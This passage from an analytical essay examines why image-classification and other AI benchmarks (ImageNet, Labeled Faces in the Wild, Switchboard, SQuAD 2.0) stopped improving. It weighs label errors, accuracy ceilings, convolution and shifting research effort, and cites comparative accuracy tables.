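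This test also has two human scores. *Surpassing Human-Level Face Verification Performance on LFW with GaussianFace* (2014) reports 97.53% for people who saw tightly cropped faces and 98.52% for its own system. *Tackling Face Verification Edge Cases* (2023) gives human accuracy as 99.2%, the score for people who saw the whole picture. A network called DeepID2+ passed the higher score in December 2014 with 99.47%, two months before Microsoft's announcement about ImageNet.

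DeepID3 made 28 mistakes, and its predecessor, DeepID2+, made 32. Three of the test pairs had wrong labels. After Sun and colleagues corrected them, both systems had 29 mistakes, so the benchmark could no longer rank the two.

### How early the flattening was

| Benchmark | Deep networks took the lead | Systems passed the human score | Marked slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | 2014 | December 2014 | About February 2015 |
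| ImageNet, top-5 | 2012 | 2015 | After 2015 |
| Switchboard | 2011 | 2016, or by 2021 on IBM's measure | After early 2017 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | At release, 2018 | March 2019 | After March 2019 |
| ImageNet, top-1 | 2012 | | After mid-2021 |

MNIST flattened earlier than any of these benchmarks. Its plain accuracy has barely moved since 1998. By the contest's top-5 measure, ImageNet flattened after face verification but before speech recognition and the language benchmarks. By top-1 accuracy, which researchers have used since the contest, it flattened two years after SQuAD 2.0. The claim that image classification flattened first is therefore roughly true by the contest's measure but false by the one researchers use now.

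### An early start

One explanation is that researchers applied deep learning to images early. If that were enough, benchmarks should flatten in the order in which deep networks became the leading method on them. The comparison with language fits this prediction, since pretrained language models made their large gains about five years after steady progress on image classification began.

A head start for deep networks can't explain why image classification flattened early, because the time from when they took the lead to when progress slowed varied too much across benchmarks. It was about one year for faces, three for ImageNet top-5 and more than five for Switchboard, a speech benchmark. Deep networks took the lead on Switchboard a year before they did on ImageNet, but progress there slowed more than a year later than on ImageNet. On faces, they took the lead two years after AlexNet, and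 nearly all the errors were gone within about a year.

### Convolution, labelled images and graphics processors

Perhaps images suited the new methods unusually well. Hinton and colleagues recall that researchers had tried neural networks for speech two decades earlier, but lacked the hardware and training methods for many layers and large amounts of data. Graphics processors later helped with both speech and images, within a few years of each other. This helps to explain why progress in both fields sped up around 2010, but not why their curves later diverged.

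Convolution is a better candidate for explaining why image classification flattened early. Convolutional filters apply the same weights across the whole input, which suits images better than sound. The same pattern usually means different things at a low pitch and a very high one, so speech researchers shared weights only between nearby frequencies. Convolution also helped less in speech recognition. In IBM's 2015 tests, a convolutional network had a word error rate of 10.4% and a fully connected one 10.3%, although combining them lowered it to 9.6%. On ImageNet, every winner from 2012 on was convolutional.

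The first jump was about the same size in image classification and speech recognition, but image classification improved faster afterwards. ImageNet's winning error fell by a further 78% in the three years after AlexNet. Error on the Switchboard speech benchmark fell by 53% in about four years, even though the training data grew from 309 hours of speech to almost 2,000. Speech researchers later borrowed network designs from image recognition, including a residual network with 25 convolutional layers in IBM's 2017 system.

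Large labelled datasets also mattered, but more data did not always produce better results. DeepID3 was trained on about 300,000 face images and outperformed one system trained on 4 million and another on 500 million.

Together these advantages explain why accuracy on image benchmarks rose so steeply. A steep rise removes the correctable errors sooner, so the curve flattens earlier, but it flattens only if accuracy has a limit.

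### A score that cannot pass 100%

Accuracy at choosing from a fixed list of answers cannot exceed 100%, so gains must shrink as it nears that limit. If this were the only reason a curve flattened, plotting the error rate on a logarithmic scale would straighten it. That mostly works for CIFAR-10, but the curves for the ImageNet Challenge after 2015 and top-1 accuracy after mid-2021 flatten on every scale. Progress in object detection also slowed in 2016, when scores were still well below their limit.

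The contest reached low error rates sooner because it allowed five guesses per image. A 50-layer residual network is wrong on about 24% of validation images with one guess and 7.5% with five. This scoring rule probably explains much of the gap between the two ImageNet dates in the table.

### Wrong and arbitrary labels

If faulty labels stopped the rise in top-1 accuracy, the best models should cluster just below the ceiling those labels set, roughly 91%, and they do. Gains on the original labels should also be smaller when measured on corrected labels. Volkov and colleagues tested EfficientNet-L2, the network design behind the records of late 2019 and 2020, and EVA-02, the model that comes closest to the ceiling.

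| Images | EfficientNet-L2 | EVA-02 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, original labels | 89.8% | 91.3% | 72.5% |
| All, corrected labels | 90.5% | 91.4% | 77.6% |
| One listed class, original label right | 96.0% | 96.9% | 80.9% |
| One listed class, original label wrong | 36.3% | 35.6% | 46.1% |
| Several listed classes, original label right | 95.4% | 96.7% | 80.6% |
| Several listed classes, original label wrong | 31.9% | 29.8% | 40.2% |

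All rows except the first use the corrected labels. EVA-02 leads EfficientNet-L2 by 1.5 points on the original labels and 0.9 on the corrected ones, so correcting the labels removes more than 40% of its lead. On the mislabelled images, EVA-02 is slightly worse than EfficientNet-L2 at identifying what they show. The language model GPT-5.4 is much less accurate overall but more accurate than both classifiers on those images, presumably because it learned less from ImageNet's labels.

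The Lion optimizer gives similar evidence, since it raised zero-shot accuracy far more than accuracy after fine-tuning on ImageNet's labels.

Speech recognition benchmarks also have faulty reference answers. When IBM's system reached 4.3% error on Switchboard, Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury (2021), in *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition*, described the result as practically the limit of the benchmark. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) had a linguist check the reference transcripts. Most of the corrections undid a script that had split every contraction in two, turning "I'm" into "I am". The corrected transcripts lowered the same system's error from 4.4% to 2.7%, and changes to the scoring rules lowered it to 2.3%, so the transcripts and scoring together had accounted for about half of the errors.

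ImageNet's single labels for crowded pictures add a problem that a transcript, which is meant to record every word, mostly avoids.

Arbitrary labels are a weaker explanation for the 2016 slowdown. Allowing five guesses per image made them matter less, and perhaps half of even the last winner's errors were avoidable.

### Concentration on one test

Researchers also put an unusual amount of work into ImageNet. Freiesleben and Zezulka write that the contest effectively became the field's measure of progress, and that dropout and batch normalisation spread because they raised ImageNet scores. In an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt describes companies competing fiercely to recognise dog breeds. Model builders often tested designs on CIFAR-10, which appears in more than 15,000 papers, before scaling them up to ImageNet. In Ott and colleagues' data, the most popular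 5% of computer vision datasets appear in as many papers as the other 95%.

Image classification may have flattened early because so many people worked on the same images that the easier improvements ran out quickly. But Switchboard and Labeled Faces in the Wild were also the standard tests in their fields, and they flattened at quite different speeds. Comparing effort properly would require the number of serious attempts per year on each benchmark, which a list of record scores doesn't include.

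Concentration could also leave models fitted to the test. Results on new images largely rule out tuning to the particular photographs, but models can still specialise in the kind of picture the benchmark uses. Volkov and colleagues cut out each labelled object and tested models on the crops. EVA-02 fell from 91.4% on whole pictures to 58.0%, while the language model Gemma 4 fell from 75.4% to 59.7%, slightly ahead of EVA-02. This is a harsh test, because many of the crops are small and ImageNet classifiers train on whole pictures. Even so, EVA-02 lost a 16-point lead when the format changed, which suggests that part of the classifiers' advantage is specific to the benchmark.

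### The departure of effort

Accuracy may have levelled off because researchers moved on. If so, attempts to improve it should have dropped earlier or at the same time. Fewer teams entered the contest's classification task in 2016, the year of the slowdown, which offers some support for this explanation. But top-1 accuracy still rose quickly from 2019 to 2021, two to four years after the last contest.

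The timing of the later slowdown doesn't fit the explanation that progress slowed because researchers left. The record nearly stopped rising in mid-2021, but the number of high scores researchers reported didn't fall sharply until 2023. It seems more likely that researchers left because progress had slowed.

The number of results would hardly change, however, if two or three of the organisations that mattered most lost interest in 2021, because only a few could train on billions of images. Hardt dates the end of the ImageNet era to the success of transformers in language processing, which gave those companies an obvious reason to move to other work.

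The general-purpose models they built instead are not yet better ImageNet classifiers, so building them drew effort away from the benchmark without raising its record accuracy. On the 625 classes that Kisel and colleagues relabelled, EVA-02 leads GPT-4o by 13.7 points on the original labels and by 7.7 on the corrected ones.

### General causes and causes specific to images

A benchmark in any field can flatten because scores have a maximum, some reference answers are wrong, researchers lose interest, or no new methods appear for a while. These general causes explain why accuracy levelled off at all. The fit between convolution and photographs is more specific to vision, and the single labels for crowded pictures and the five-guess rule are specific to ImageNet. These specific causes mostly explain how fast accuracy rose and when it levelled off.

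The mix of causes also differs from case to case. On MNIST, too few errors remain to rank the best systems. ImageNet's top-5 error was close to zero by 2017, but results in the final contest still separated the leading teams, and progress in object detection had slowed at the same time. A pause between new designs therefore probably contributed as much to the 2016 slowdown as the shortage of errors did. Top-1 accuracy was still nine points below 100% when its rise slowed in 2021, and flaws in the labels are the best explanation. Reduced effort became a factor later, and hardly anyone has tried to beat the record since 2023.

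### How to tell a label limit from lost effort

Accuracy on the original labels could have levelled off at 91% because errors in those labels concealed further progress, or because researchers put less effort into the benchmark. Scoring the successive record models from 2021 onwards on corrected labels would show which is right. If label errors were the cause, accuracy on the corrected labels should have kept rising after the official record stalled. Reduced effort should have made both scores stall together, and a serious new attempt should then raise the corrected score again.

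Volkov and colleagues supplied corrected test labels, but the ten models they tested are not a series of successive records. On the corrected labels, EVA-02 scores 0.9 points higher than EfficientNet-L2, a real but small gain, and still misclassifies 8.6% of the images. The gain is hard to interpret because both models learned from ImageNet's training labels, which Volkov and colleagues did not correct. A stall on the corrected test labels could mean that researchers had stopped trying, or that faulty training labels were limiting the models' accuracy.

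A cleaner experiment would fine-tune current models on corrected training images, using as much computation as the record attempts of 2021 and 2022, and score them on both the original and the corrected validation labels. If accuracy rose sharply only on the corrected labels, that would suggest the original labels were the obstacle. Testing models on harder images is a poor substitute. Guo estimates that between 36% and 44% of the images in ImageNet-Hard have a wrong label, depending on the estimation method, so a low score there could reflect the labels as easily as the models.
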